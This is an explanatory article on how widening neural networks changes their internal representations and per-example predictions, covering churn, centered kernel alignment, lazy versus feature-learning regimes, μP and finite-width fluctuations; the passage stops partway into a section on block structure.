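# How increasing network width changes learned representations and example-level predictions

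## What network width is and how two trained networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Adding layers makes a network deeper, and adding units to each layer makes it wider.

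Wider networks usually score better on average, but average scores don't show whether networks of different widths learn the same features or give the same answer on each input.

### Width, depth and parameter count

In a fully connected network, each unit adds up the outputs of all the units in the previous layer, using its own weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Width, written N, is the number of units in a layer. Two neighbouring layers of width N have N² weights between them, so the parameter count grows much faster than the width. For example, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 units each have 10,000 weights between them, and doubling their width raises that to 40,000. Five hidden layers of 100 units also have 40,000 weights between them, so you can't tell a network's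 shape from its parameter count alone.

A convolutional network, a standard design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. A layer's width is its number of channels. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) measure width this way in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, where they train image networks of many sizes.

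A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes a list of N numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer. N is the network's width, also called the dimension of its hidden state. Other parts of the network usually grow with it. Vyas and colleagues give the feedforward block in each layer 4N units. They use a fixed number of attention heads, the parallel components that move information between tokens, so each head works with more dimensions as N grows. The largest version of GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has a width of 12,288.

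Width and depth improve accuracy at different rates. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry a block's input past it, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 14 layers, increasing the number of channels tenfold raised test accuracy from 92.0% to 96.0%. At the ordinary width, going from 32 layers to 164 raised it only from 93.5% to 94.4%. The effect of widening also depends on the parameterization, the rule for scaling initial weights, outputs and learning rates as width changes.

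### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different predictions. Suppose each sorts the same 100 emails into spam and not spam, and each gets 90 right. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on every email. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 20 emails, because with only two labels a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. Each shared mistake removes two disagreements, so they can disagree on any even number of emails from 0 to 20. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on each email with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or on 18 emails on average.

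The share of inputs on which two trained models give different answers is their churn. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, state the general ceiling:

$$\text{churn}(A,B) \le \text{error rate}(A) + \text{error rate}(B)$$

The rate at which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates, because whenever their predictions differ, at least one of them is wrong. This bound holds for any number of classes. With more than two classes, however, both models can be wrong on the same input and still disagree, since they can predict different wrong classes.

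Disagreement also has a minimum, which matters for width because wider networks tend to be more accurate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives this minimum as the difference between the two error rates. Under both limits, a narrow and a wide 14-layer network from the example above, with error rates of 8% and 4%, must disagree on at least 4% of the test images and can disagree on at most 12%. The improvement in accuracy accounts for 4 points of disagreement. Any more means that the wide network also gets some images wrong that the narrow one had right, or that both are wrong with different labels.

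Real networks fall between the limits. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same 50-layer ResNet ten times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and changed only the random elements of training. Each run reached about 76% accuracy, and two runs disagreed on 15.2% of the test images on average. At this accuracy, churn could be at most 48%, and independent errors would produce at least 36%, so the runs shared most of their mistakes. About 6% of the images that one run classified correctly received a different answer in another run, compared with about 45% of the images it misclassified.

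Much of this randomness comes from the seed, the random number that fixes a network's initial weights and, in some studies, the order of its training data. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the same researchers held the initial weights and data order constant, first separately and then together. Two runs that shared neither disagreed on 8.0% of images. Sharing only the initial weights reduced disagreement to 5.7%, while sharing only the data order left it at 7.9%. Sharing both eliminated disagreement on ordinary processors. On graphics chips, which most training uses, runs that shared both still disagreed on 3.7% of images because the chips' arithmetic varies from run to run.

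A narrow and a wide network cannot share their initial weights, because their weight matrices have different sizes. Some of the churn between them therefore comes from different initial weights, as it does between two networks of the same width that started from different seeds. The churn between those same-width networks is the fair baseline. A churn of 8% between a narrow and a wide network would be little evidence that width matters if two narrow networks also differed on 8% of examples.

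### Why neurons cannot be matched one to one

The outputs of two networks are easy to match up, because output three stands for the same class in both. Their internal representations are harder to compare. A unit's activation is the number it outputs, and a layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces for that input. Unit 17 of one network has no reason to correspond to unit 17 of another, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. If two layers have different widths, their units can't be paired one-to-one, because the wider layer has units left over.

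One way to compare two networks is to search for units that respond alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes two attempts. In 2015, Li and colleagues paired units by how strongly their activations correlated. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked for groups of units in one network that linear combinations of units in the other could reproduce, and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers. Matching units is difficult partly because a feature can be spread over many units, as a direction in the space of activations, and two networks can spread the same feature in different ways.

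Kornblith and colleagues get around this by comparing *inputs* instead of units. For each pair of inputs they ask how similar the two look to a given layer, and they do this separately in each network. Two cat photographs may produce similar activations in both networks even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. The full table of these similarities is the feature kernel. For a layer of width N, with $a_k(x)$ the activation of unit k on input x, its entries are

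$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k(x_i)\,a_k(x_j)$$

With P inputs, the kernel has P rows and P columns, whatever the layer's width. Reordering or rotating the units leaves every entry unchanged.

### Centered kernel alignment

To reduce two such tables to one score, Kornblith and colleagues use centered kernel alignment, or CKA. First subtract from each unit its average activation over the inputs, so that a constant offset does not count as similarity. Then compute the two kernels, K and L, from the centered activations, multiply them entry by entry, add up, and divide by their sizes:

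$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the linear version, the usual choice. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to an overall scale. The factor 1/N cancels because scaling a table doesn't change the angle.

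In a small example of the arithmetic, three photographs, two of cats and one of a truck, pass through a layer with two units and a layer with three.

| Input | Layer of width 2 | Layer of width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First cat | (4, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Second cat | (2, 0) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Truck | (0, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |

The unit averages are (2, 1) in the narrow layer and (1, 2, 1) in the wide one. After subtracting them, the first cat becomes (2, −1) in the narrow layer and (−1, 1, −1) in the wide one, and so on for the others. The kernels, without the factor 1/N, are

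$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 & -6 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -6 & -2 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 6 & -6 \\ -3 & -6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding the products gives 153. The squared entries of K sum to 172 and those of L to 216, so CKA = 153 / √(172 × 216) ≈ 0.79. The score is fairly high because both layers separate the truck from the cats, but it is below 1 because the second cat is nearer the truck in the narrow layer and the first cat is nearer in the wide one.

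Older measures such as canonical correlation analysis give the same score after any invertible linear remixing of a layer's units, a change that the next layer's weights could undo. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this makes them uninformative for wide layers: once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, every such measure assigns the same score to every full-rank representation, however different the features. CKA avoids this because it is invariant only to reorderings, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

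They also trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different seeds. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and no more than about 15% for any variant of canonical correlation. On transformers, all the methods did reasonably well. CKA has since become one of the most widely used measures of this kind, though raw scores can be inflated when a layer is wide relative to the number of test inputs (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

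### Measuring answers one example at a time

Churn measures only whether predicted labels differ. Logits, the raw scores a network gives to classes or tokens before they are converted to probabilities, allow a finer comparison. Vyas and colleagues plot the logit of the correct class or token over training for a single test image or hidden word, with one curve for each width. If the curves overlap, the networks agree on the score for that example as well as the label.

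To cover a whole test set they compute a root-mean-square logit gap. Write $z_N(x)$ for the correct-class logit of a network of width N and $z_*(x)$ for that of the widest network they trained, which serves as a stand-in for infinite width. Over P test inputs the gap is

$$\text{gap}(N) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{x}\big(z_N(x) - z_*(x)\big)^2}$$

and they report it on a relative scale.

Two networks can have a large logit gap on an image and still predict the same label. For example, their logits for "cat" might be 4 and 7, but both predict "cat" because no other class comes close. When "cat" and "fox" are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change the label. Bhojanapalli and colleagues define a network's confidence as the difference between its top two probabilities, and show that two networks can predict different labels only where the total difference between their probabilities exceeds the smaller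 of their two confidences. Churn therefore concentrates on examples where the top two classes have similar probabilities. The logit gap also misses changes among the wrong classes, because it tracks only the correct one.

Neither measure separates the effect of the random seed from a lasting effect of the architecture. To separate them, researchers train many networks of each architecture and record per-example accuracy, the share of those networks that classify a given image correctly. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 100 narrow ResNets with 62 layers and 100 ResNets with 14 layers and twice the width. The two groups' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was statistically indistinguishable, but they tended to misclassify different images. Their per-example accuracy differed much more than that of two separate groups of 100 networks that all had the 62-layer architecture. Because the two architectures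 differ in depth as well as width, the difference cannot be attributed to width alone.

Per-example accuracy and churn also measure different things. If 70% of narrow networks and 70% of wide ones label an image correctly, width has no systematic effect on accuracy for that image, but a narrow and a wide network drawn at random will still disagree on its label at least 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

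### Same answers without the same features

Comparing two networks' outputs only partly shows whether their representations differ. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two networks give clearly different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with matching outputs may produce them from quite different features.

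*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that, for ReLU and similar activation functions, the range of similarity scores compatible with a single function grows as a layer widens, until it reaches a fixed maximum. A wide enough network can even score up to 1 against a reference network that computes an entirely different function. One can build such a network by inserting the reference network's units in groups whose effects on the output cancel, then duplicating and enlarging them until they dominate the kernel. The proof does not establish that ordinary training produces networks close to these constructed ones.

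## What theory predicts when a network is made wider

A wide layer can in principle hold almost any representation. To find out which one training reaches, theorists calculate how training behaves in the infinite-width limit, where the width N goes to infinity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares this method to gas physics, where a calculation for infinitely many particles accurately describes a real, finite volume of gas.

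A network can approach different limits as its width grows, depending on its parameterization. Under some parameterizations, the hidden features of a very wide network stay at their random starting values, while under others the network learns features at any width.

### How far hidden activations move

Take a network with an input x of D numbers, several hidden layers of width N and a single output f:

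$$h^{1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\,W^{0}x,\qquad h^{\ell+1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,W^{\ell}\phi(h^{\ell}),\qquad f=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\,w\cdot\phi(h^{L})$$

Here φ is the nonlinear function, $h^{\ell}$ holds the values of the units in layer ℓ before φ acts on them, $W^{\ell}$ and $w$ are the weights, and α sets the scale of the output. Every weight starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A sum of N such terms is typically about √N in size, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Dividing by √N therefore gives the hidden activations a size of about 1 at any width, and the output a size of about α.

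Vyas and colleagues use this network to estimate how far the hidden activations move at the start of training. Their argument has four steps and gives sizes only up to constant factors.

1. A small change in one unit of the last hidden layer changes the output by about α/√N times as much, because the output formula multiplies that unit by α/√N and by a weight of size about 1.
2. A training step with learning rate η changes the output by about η times the sum, over all weights, of the output's squared sensitivity to each weight. The N output weights each have a sensitivity of about α/√N, so their squares add up to about α². Each hidden layer adds an amount of the same order. For the output to learn at the same speed whatever α is, the learning rate must be η = η₀/α², where η₀ does not depend on α or N.
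3. The output's sensitivity to one hidden weight is about α/√N × 1/√N = α/N. A step therefore moves that weight by about η₀/α² × α/N = η₀/(αN).
4. A hidden unit adds up N incoming terms, each with a factor 1/√N. The weight changes line up with the activations that they multiply, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The unit moves by about N × 1/√N × η₀/(αN).

The result is

$$\Delta h \;\sim\; \frac{\eta_0}{\alpha\sqrt N}$$

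With α = 1 the movement shrinks as the network widens. With α = 1/√N the two factors cancel and the movement is the same at every width. For η₀ = 1, the sizes are:

| Output scale | Width N | Learning rate | Change in one hidden weight | Change in a hidden activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| α = 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| α = 1/√N | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| α = 1/√N | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

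The activations start at a size of about 1. With α = 1, a step changes them by about 10% in the narrow network and 1% in the wide one. The wide network can still fit its training data even though each unit barely changes, because 10,000 units that each move by 0.01 in a coordinated way change the output by 1/√10,000 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

The product α√N controls how far the activations move, so they move by 0.1 both in a network of width 100 with α = 1 and in one of width 10,000 with α = 0.1. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, explain the boundary between feature and lazy training by comparing two times. Features take a time of about α√N to change substantially, while a network with frozen features fits its data in a time of about 1. If α√N is much larger than 1, training finishes before the features have changed much.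 Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, reach the same formula by varying the size of the initial weights.

### Lazy training, feature learning and the three parameterizations

Training with frozen features is called the lazy, or kernel, regime. What the network learns in this regime depends on its neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures, for each pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. The NTK depends on how sensitive the output is to the weights, whereas the feature kernel depends on the activations of one layer. In the lazy limit, the NTK stays constant during training, so the network becomes a fixed kernel method. It predicts the output for a new input by combining the training labels according to similarities that were set before training.

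Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compare the scaling rules that people use.

- Standard parameterization is the default in software such as PyTorch. The formulas contain no scaling factors, and the weights into each hidden or output unit start with variance 1/N instead.
- Neural tangent parameterization is the network above with α = 1. It computes the same kind of random function at the start as a standard network, but its gradients scale differently.
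- Maximal update parameterization, or μP, is equivalent to the network above with α = 1/√N and a learning rate proportional to N. For networks with one hidden layer, it matches an older scaling that researchers call mean-field.

A standard network has no factor of 1/√N in its output formula, so the output's sensitivity to each output weight is about 1 in size, and the squares of these N sensitivities add up to about N. The output would blow up unless the learning rate fell as 1/N. Yang and Hu prove that this smaller learning rate puts standard networks in the lazy regime at infinite width. μP can also be written with a constant learning rate for the hidden layers. In that version, the output weights start with variance 1/N² instead of 1/N, the output layer's learning rate shrinks as 1/N, and the input layer's grows as N. The different versions of μP describe the same training. *Pre-Strings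 Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives a one-parameter family of scaling rules from the conditions for feature learning, then uses a further condition on the learning rate to select one of them.

Yang and Hu's main theorem covers all rules that scale the weights, their initial variance and the learning rate by powers of the width N. Some of these rules fail because activations or outputs diverge, or because the network's function never changes. Every other rule leads to either feature learning or kernel training at infinite width, never a mixture of the two.

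They also tested the difference on Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word so that related words get similar lists. In the NTK limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random. Under μP, cities and states separated more clearly as width grew, and the infinite-width network outperformed every finite one they tested on word analogies.

Widening a network can therefore weaken its feature learning if the parameterization does not compensate. Vyas and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks that train identically at width 128 under neural tangent parameterization and μP. Under neural tangent parameterization, wider networks trained more slowly and their kernels matched the labels less well. Under μP, they trained slightly faster and approached their limit sooner.

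### What happens to features and predictions in the feature-learning limit

Under μP, each unit of a wide layer affects the rest of the network only through averages over the whole layer, such as the entries of the feature kernel. As the width N grows, each unit's effect on these averages shrinks, and they approach fixed values. All units then train under the same conditions and differ only in their starting weights, so they behave like independent draws from one distribution, which changes during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, call this distribution the single-site process.

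This has three consequences for comparing networks. First, the feature kernels no longer depend on the initial weights, so two infinitely wide networks with different seeds would have a CKA of 1 at every layer. Their units would still not match one to one, because each unit is a separate random draw, but the distribution of activations would be the same in both. Second, networks that start from different weights would give each input the same logits and label, so initialization would cause no churn. Third, sufficiently wide networks of different widths should also agree with each other, because they are all close to the same limit. The calculation assumes a fixed sequence of training batches, so a different data order could still lead to different predictions.

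In the lazy limit, two infinitely wide networks with different seeds can still make different predictions. With α = 1, the initial output is a random value that depends on the seed and does not shrink as N grows. After training, traces of it remain in the predictions on inputs outside the training set. With α = 1/√N, the initial output shrinks towards zero as N grows. Yang and Hu prove that the initial output must be exactly zero in every feature-learning limit.

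A network that learns features can also end up as a kernel method, but with a kernel that it learned. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive predictors of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} a_\mu\,K(x,x_\mu)$$

where the $x_\mu$ are the P training examples, the $a_\mu$ are their coefficients and K is a kernel adapted to the data. One of their results requires weight decay, a constant pull of every weight towards zero. When training comes to rest, this pull balances the gradient exactly, so the weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples. For ReLU and similar functions, the output then takes the same form, whatever path training took.

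They tested this on a two-layer network of width 5,000, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The kernel formula closely matched the network's test predictions when training used weight decay, but not without it. The learned kernels also had lower test loss than the fixed kernels of the lazy regime. In this limit, the network's prediction for an image depends on which training images have similar learned features.

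### How much a finite network differs from the limit

The kernels and outputs of a real network are averages over finitely many units, so they vary from seed to seed. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate this variation under μP. They write the probability of each possible set of kernels and predictions as proportional to exp(N·S), where S does not depend on N. As N grows, the probability concentrates around the infinite-width values, and close to them it approaches a bell curve with a variance proportional to 1/N. For the output on one input x, this gives

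$$\text{Var}\,f_N(x)\approx\frac{v(x)}{N},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,f_N(x)\approx f_\infty(x)+\frac{b(x)}{N}$$

where the average and variance are over seeds, and v and b depend on the input, the task and the training time, but not on N. The typical fluctuation is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks as N^(−1/2).

The mean output also shifts, because the output depends nonlinearly on the kernel. Suppose the remaining error on some part of the task decays as exp(−Kt), where t is training time and K varies slightly between seeds. Decreasing K raises the error more than increasing K by the same amount lowers it, so the average error across seeds is larger than the error at the average K. The difference is proportional to the variance of K, which is of order 1/N. The average K also shifts by order 1/N.

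For widths 128 and 2048, the two factors are:

| | N = 128 | N = 2048 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation between seeds, 1/√N | 0.088 | 0.022 | 4 |
| Shift of the mean, 1/N | 0.0078 | 0.00049 | 16 |
| Seed variance, 1/N | 0.0078 | 0.00049 | 16 |

Theory fixes the ratios, while the actual sizes also depend on v and b.

As an invented example, suppose an infinitely wide network gives "cat" a logit 0.30 higher than "fox" on some photograph. Suppose also that at width 128 this margin has a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds and a mean 0.16 below the infinite-width value. At width 2048, the standard deviation would then be 0.10 and the mean would be 0.01 below the infinite-width value.

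| | N = 128 | N = 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin for "cat" | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of seeds that answer "fox" | 36% | 0.2% |
| Chance that two seeds disagree | 46% | 0.4% |

Averaging the outputs of 16 narrow networks reduces the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.10, as low as that of a single wide network. But the mean margin stays at 0.14, so about 8% of such ensembles would still answer "fox". Averaging reduces the variance across seeds but not the bias from narrow width.

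Few photographs have margins small enough for a change of seed to flip the predicted class. If margins across a test set are spread evenly around zero, the share of such photographs shrinks with width N as 1/√N. Churn between seeds would then fall only fourfold from width 128 to 2048, although seed variance falls sixteenfold.

The average squared error combines both effects. If y is the correct output, then to leading order

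$$\mathbb{E}\,(f_N-y)^2\approx(f_\infty-y)^2+\frac{2b\,(f_\infty-y)+v}{N}$$

so theory predicts that the gap in loss between a finite network and the limit also falls as 1/N.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the predictions on 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The squared distance of kernels and predictions from their infinite-width values scaled as 1/width, as predicted. Stronger feature learning made networks with different random seeds agree more on a test input. In the lazy regime, a network that starts with an unusually small kernel keeps it throughout training. With feature learning, such a network's error stays larger for longer, which makes its kernel grow.

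Finite-width corrections grow with depth and with the amount of training data. In a four-layer linear network, the variance of the kernels accumulated from layer to layer. In a two-layer linear network of width N that learned P unstructured examples, the variance of the training error across seeds was proportional to P/N rather than 1/N, and the leading-order formula failed once P approached N. By this estimate, the formula would fail for a network of width 2048 trained on 50,000 images. However, the estimate may not apply to real images, which are far more structured than the data it comes from.

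In a more realistic test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with eight seeds at each width. Wider networks did better both individually and when averaged over seeds, so narrow networks had bias as well as variance. Much of the bias arose because the averaged narrow networks learned more slowly. This slowdown was proportional to 1/N at large widths N, but not at widths below about 100. At a given point in training, wider networks had higher variance across seeds because they had learned more by then, but at equal ensemble training accuracy their variance was consistently lower.

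### The learning rate when widths differ

Comparing widths fairly requires a suitable learning rate for each network. Otherwise, two networks' predictions may differ because one of them trained badly. Vyas and colleagues trained transformers of several widths under standard parameterization with a single learning rate. That rate was too high for the widest networks, whose loss stayed flat.

Under μP, the best learning rate for a small network tends to be about right for a large one, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse its settings. Researchers had observed this for years before Hayou (2026) gave the first proof in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. The proof covers linear networks of any depth in which only the hidden layers are trained, using gradient descent on a fixed dataset with squared error.

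The output of such a network after one step is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP, the coefficient of η² shrinks as N^(−1/2), that of η³ as N^(−1), and so on, so only the linear term remains at infinite width. The loss is then a parabola in η, so its minimum has a formula. With a single training example of unit size and L trainable layers, the best learning rate is 1/L, because each layer then contributes 1/L of the required change. The best rate for a finite network differs from this limit by order N^(−1/2).

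After more steps, the higher powers of η no longer vanish. Hayou proves that the best learning rate still converges to a nonzero constant if the infinite-width loss has a single minimum. Under standard parameterization, the best first-step rate goes to zero as the network widens, while under neural tangent parameterization it grows without bound. In Hayou's experiments, the best rate was also stable across widths for ReLU networks trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates.

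Most large models still use standard parameterization, with a learning rate that engineers retune at each size. By the argument above, these networks should barely learn features when they are very wide, but in practice they learn them well. Their best learning rates often fall only as about N^(−1/2), much more slowly than the theoretical limit of 1/N. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss function. With squared error, the training signal is the output minus the target, so an output that blows up produces an even larger update. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, where the signal is the predicted probability minus the target, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become.

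Haas and colleagues prove that this allows standard networks to train stably under plain gradient descent with learning rates as large as order N^(−1/2). At that rate, the hidden layers change by the same amount at every width, so they learn features even in the infinite-width limit. The input layer's learning still fades as the network widens. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 matched the predicted scaling at widths of 512 and below, and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters showed similar learning-rate trends.

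The logits of these networks grow as √N, however, so the networks do not approach a common set of logits. Making a network 16 times wider would make its logits about four times larger. If a narrow network gives "cat" a logit one unit above "fox" and no other class matters, its probability for "cat" is 73%. In the wider network, the difference would be about four units and the probability about 98%, with the same predicted label. Haas and colleagues suggest that this growth may partly explain why neural networks are often overconfident, and that wide networks under μP may be better calibrated.

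### Where the predictions may fail

Yang and Hu's results hold when the number of training steps stays fixed as width goes to infinity. But larger models train for longer, and Vyas and colleagues caution that their own results do not cover limits in which width and training time increase together.

The total amount of data matters for the same reason. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) point out that the usual limit, with a fixed batch size and number of steps, describes wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the total data is large compared with the model. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a few strong directions emerged from the random starting weight matrices and developed similarly at widths 256 and 2048. On ImageNet and in language modelling, training reorganized the whole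 matrix, which the theory of a few strong directions does not capture.

Depth also limits how well infinite-width theory describes a network. In fully connected networks, finite-width corrections become important once depth grows in proportion to width. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, departs from the infinite-width limit sooner, according to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026). At width N this happens after on the order of √N applications, or on the order of 100 at width 10,000. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, find that in residual networks with L blocks of at least two layers each, a block's contribution must shrink as 1/L to keep feature learning stable. Under this rule, their GPT-2-style language models learned stably at different sizes, while standard parameterization was often unstable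 or needed new settings.

Even at a fixed depth, small errors can build up over time. Vyas and colleagues note that a 1/N correction to the speed of learning ends up inside an exponential. Suppose that the error on part of a task decays as exp(−t) at infinite width, and as exp(−(1 − 10/N)t) at width N. The ratio of the finite network's remaining error to the limit's is then exp(10t/N):

| Training time t | N = 128 | N = 2048 |
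|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 1.10 |

A wider network therefore stays close to the infinite-width limit for longer, but any finite network drifts away from it in relative terms if training on this part of the task continues.

The standard bound on the distance between a finite network and its infinitely wide limit grows exponentially with training time, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) proves a bound that holds at all times for networks with one hidden layer. It requires the loss of the infinitely wide network to fall faster than 1/t², where t is training time, so it does not cover tasks that networks learn more slowly. For a network of width N, the bound on the squared distance shrinks as N^(−1/2) if the loss falls as 1/t³, and as 1/N if the loss falls as 1/t⁶ or faster.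 In the paper's synthetic experiments, the loss often fell fast enough for the bound to apply when the target was smooth.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the formulas for fluctuations and mean shifts with methods from physics rather than a fully rigorous proof, and kept only the leading terms of a series in 1/N. If those terms were enough, the loss gap between finite and infinite networks would fall as 1/N on every task. But late in training on ImageNet and language data, Vyas and colleagues found that the gap falls as a power of 1/N that differs from 1 and varies with the task.

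## How similar the internal representations of narrow and wide networks are

Infinite-width theory predicts that, under μP, the feature kernels of very wide networks no longer depend on the initial weights. Experiments partly support this. Wider networks usually resemble each other more, but some very large ones develop a run of layers whose representations differ from seed to seed. Similarity scores can also rise with width even when the layers are unrelated.

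### Wider networks resemble each other more

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10. Their standard network had 11 convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels. To vary the width, they multiplied the number of channels in every layer by the same factor, using 13 factors from 0.25 to 7. They then compared the final convolutional layers of each pair of networks in a group.

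Their measure builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA takes a weighted sum of the units in each layer and chooses the weights so that the two sums rise and fall together across inputs as closely as possible. The correlation between the sums is ρ₁. CCA then finds the best pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first, which gives ρ₂, and so on. A plain average of these correlations treats every direction as equally important. Morcos and colleagues found that many directions kept changing long after accuracy had settled, and regarded them as noise. They therefore weighted each correlation:

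$$d = 1-\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the share of the layer's activations that direction i accounts for, and the weights add up to 1. If two layers have one direction with a correlation of 0.95 and a weight of 0.9, and another with a correlation of 0.15 and a weight of 0.1, the weighted distance is 0.13. The distance with equal weights is 0.45.

The wider the networks in a group, the smaller the distance between their representations. Across pairs of networks, this distance, computed on training images, had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. The researchers suggest that the distance could predict test accuracy without a validation set. The correlation does not show that similarity improves accuracy, since greater width could produce both.

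Similarity measures can give different scores to layers of different sizes, so Morcos and colleagues sampled 128 channels from every final layer, which is how many the narrowest network had. Sampling discards most of a wide layer and should, if anything, make wide networks look less similar to each other, so layer size doesn't explain the trend.

The learning rate might explain some of it. In a separate experiment, 200 networks of the same design formed five clusters of similar representations that corresponded to their learning rates. The width experiment used the same optimizer settings for every width, which may have suited some widths better than others.

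Similarity also depends on the layer. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that early layers reach their maximum similarity at fewer channels than later ones. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Early layers were equally similar within each group. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than those trained on shuffled labels, but still well short of identical.

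### What wide layers keep

Wide networks can agree with one another and still have different features from a narrow one. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) compared convolutional networks with 20 and 2,048 units in the last hidden layer. Both reached 99.0% test accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To see what the layers represented, they grouped similar activation patterns and generated an image that would produce each group's average pattern.

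The narrow and wide layers both separated the ten digits, but the wide one also separated styles within a digit, such as fours with a closed top and sevens with a crossbar. On CIFAR-10, a wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, although its accuracy was 82%, against 83% for the narrow network. Individual units in the wide networks were harder to interpret because the features were spread across many units.

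This extra detail made the wide networks' features more useful for a new task. In one test, the researchers trained networks to sort CIFAR-100 images into three broad classes, then froze the networks and retrained only the final classification layer to recognise the 15 finer classes within those three. Accuracy on the broad classes hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the fine classes rose with it.

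In another test, the networks first learned how far a digit had been shifted sideways, and then the final layer learned which digit it was. Accuracy on the digits rose steeply until the layers were as wide as the 784-pixel input, where it matched the accuracy of a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. It rose more slowly after that. The widest networks beat the linear classifier, so they had done more than pass the image through unchanged. However, the narrower networks were also deeper, because the researchers kept the total number of parameters roughly constant.

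In both tests, a wider layer gave the new classifier more inputs to combine, so the individual features were not necessarily better. The gain still shows that two networks with equal accuracy on their original task can hold different amounts of information about the same image.

### The block structure of very large networks

Nguyen and colleagues found a pattern that seems to contradict the trend towards similarity. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers in each of their CIFAR-10 ResNets, which were up to ten times the normal width or up to 164 layers deep.

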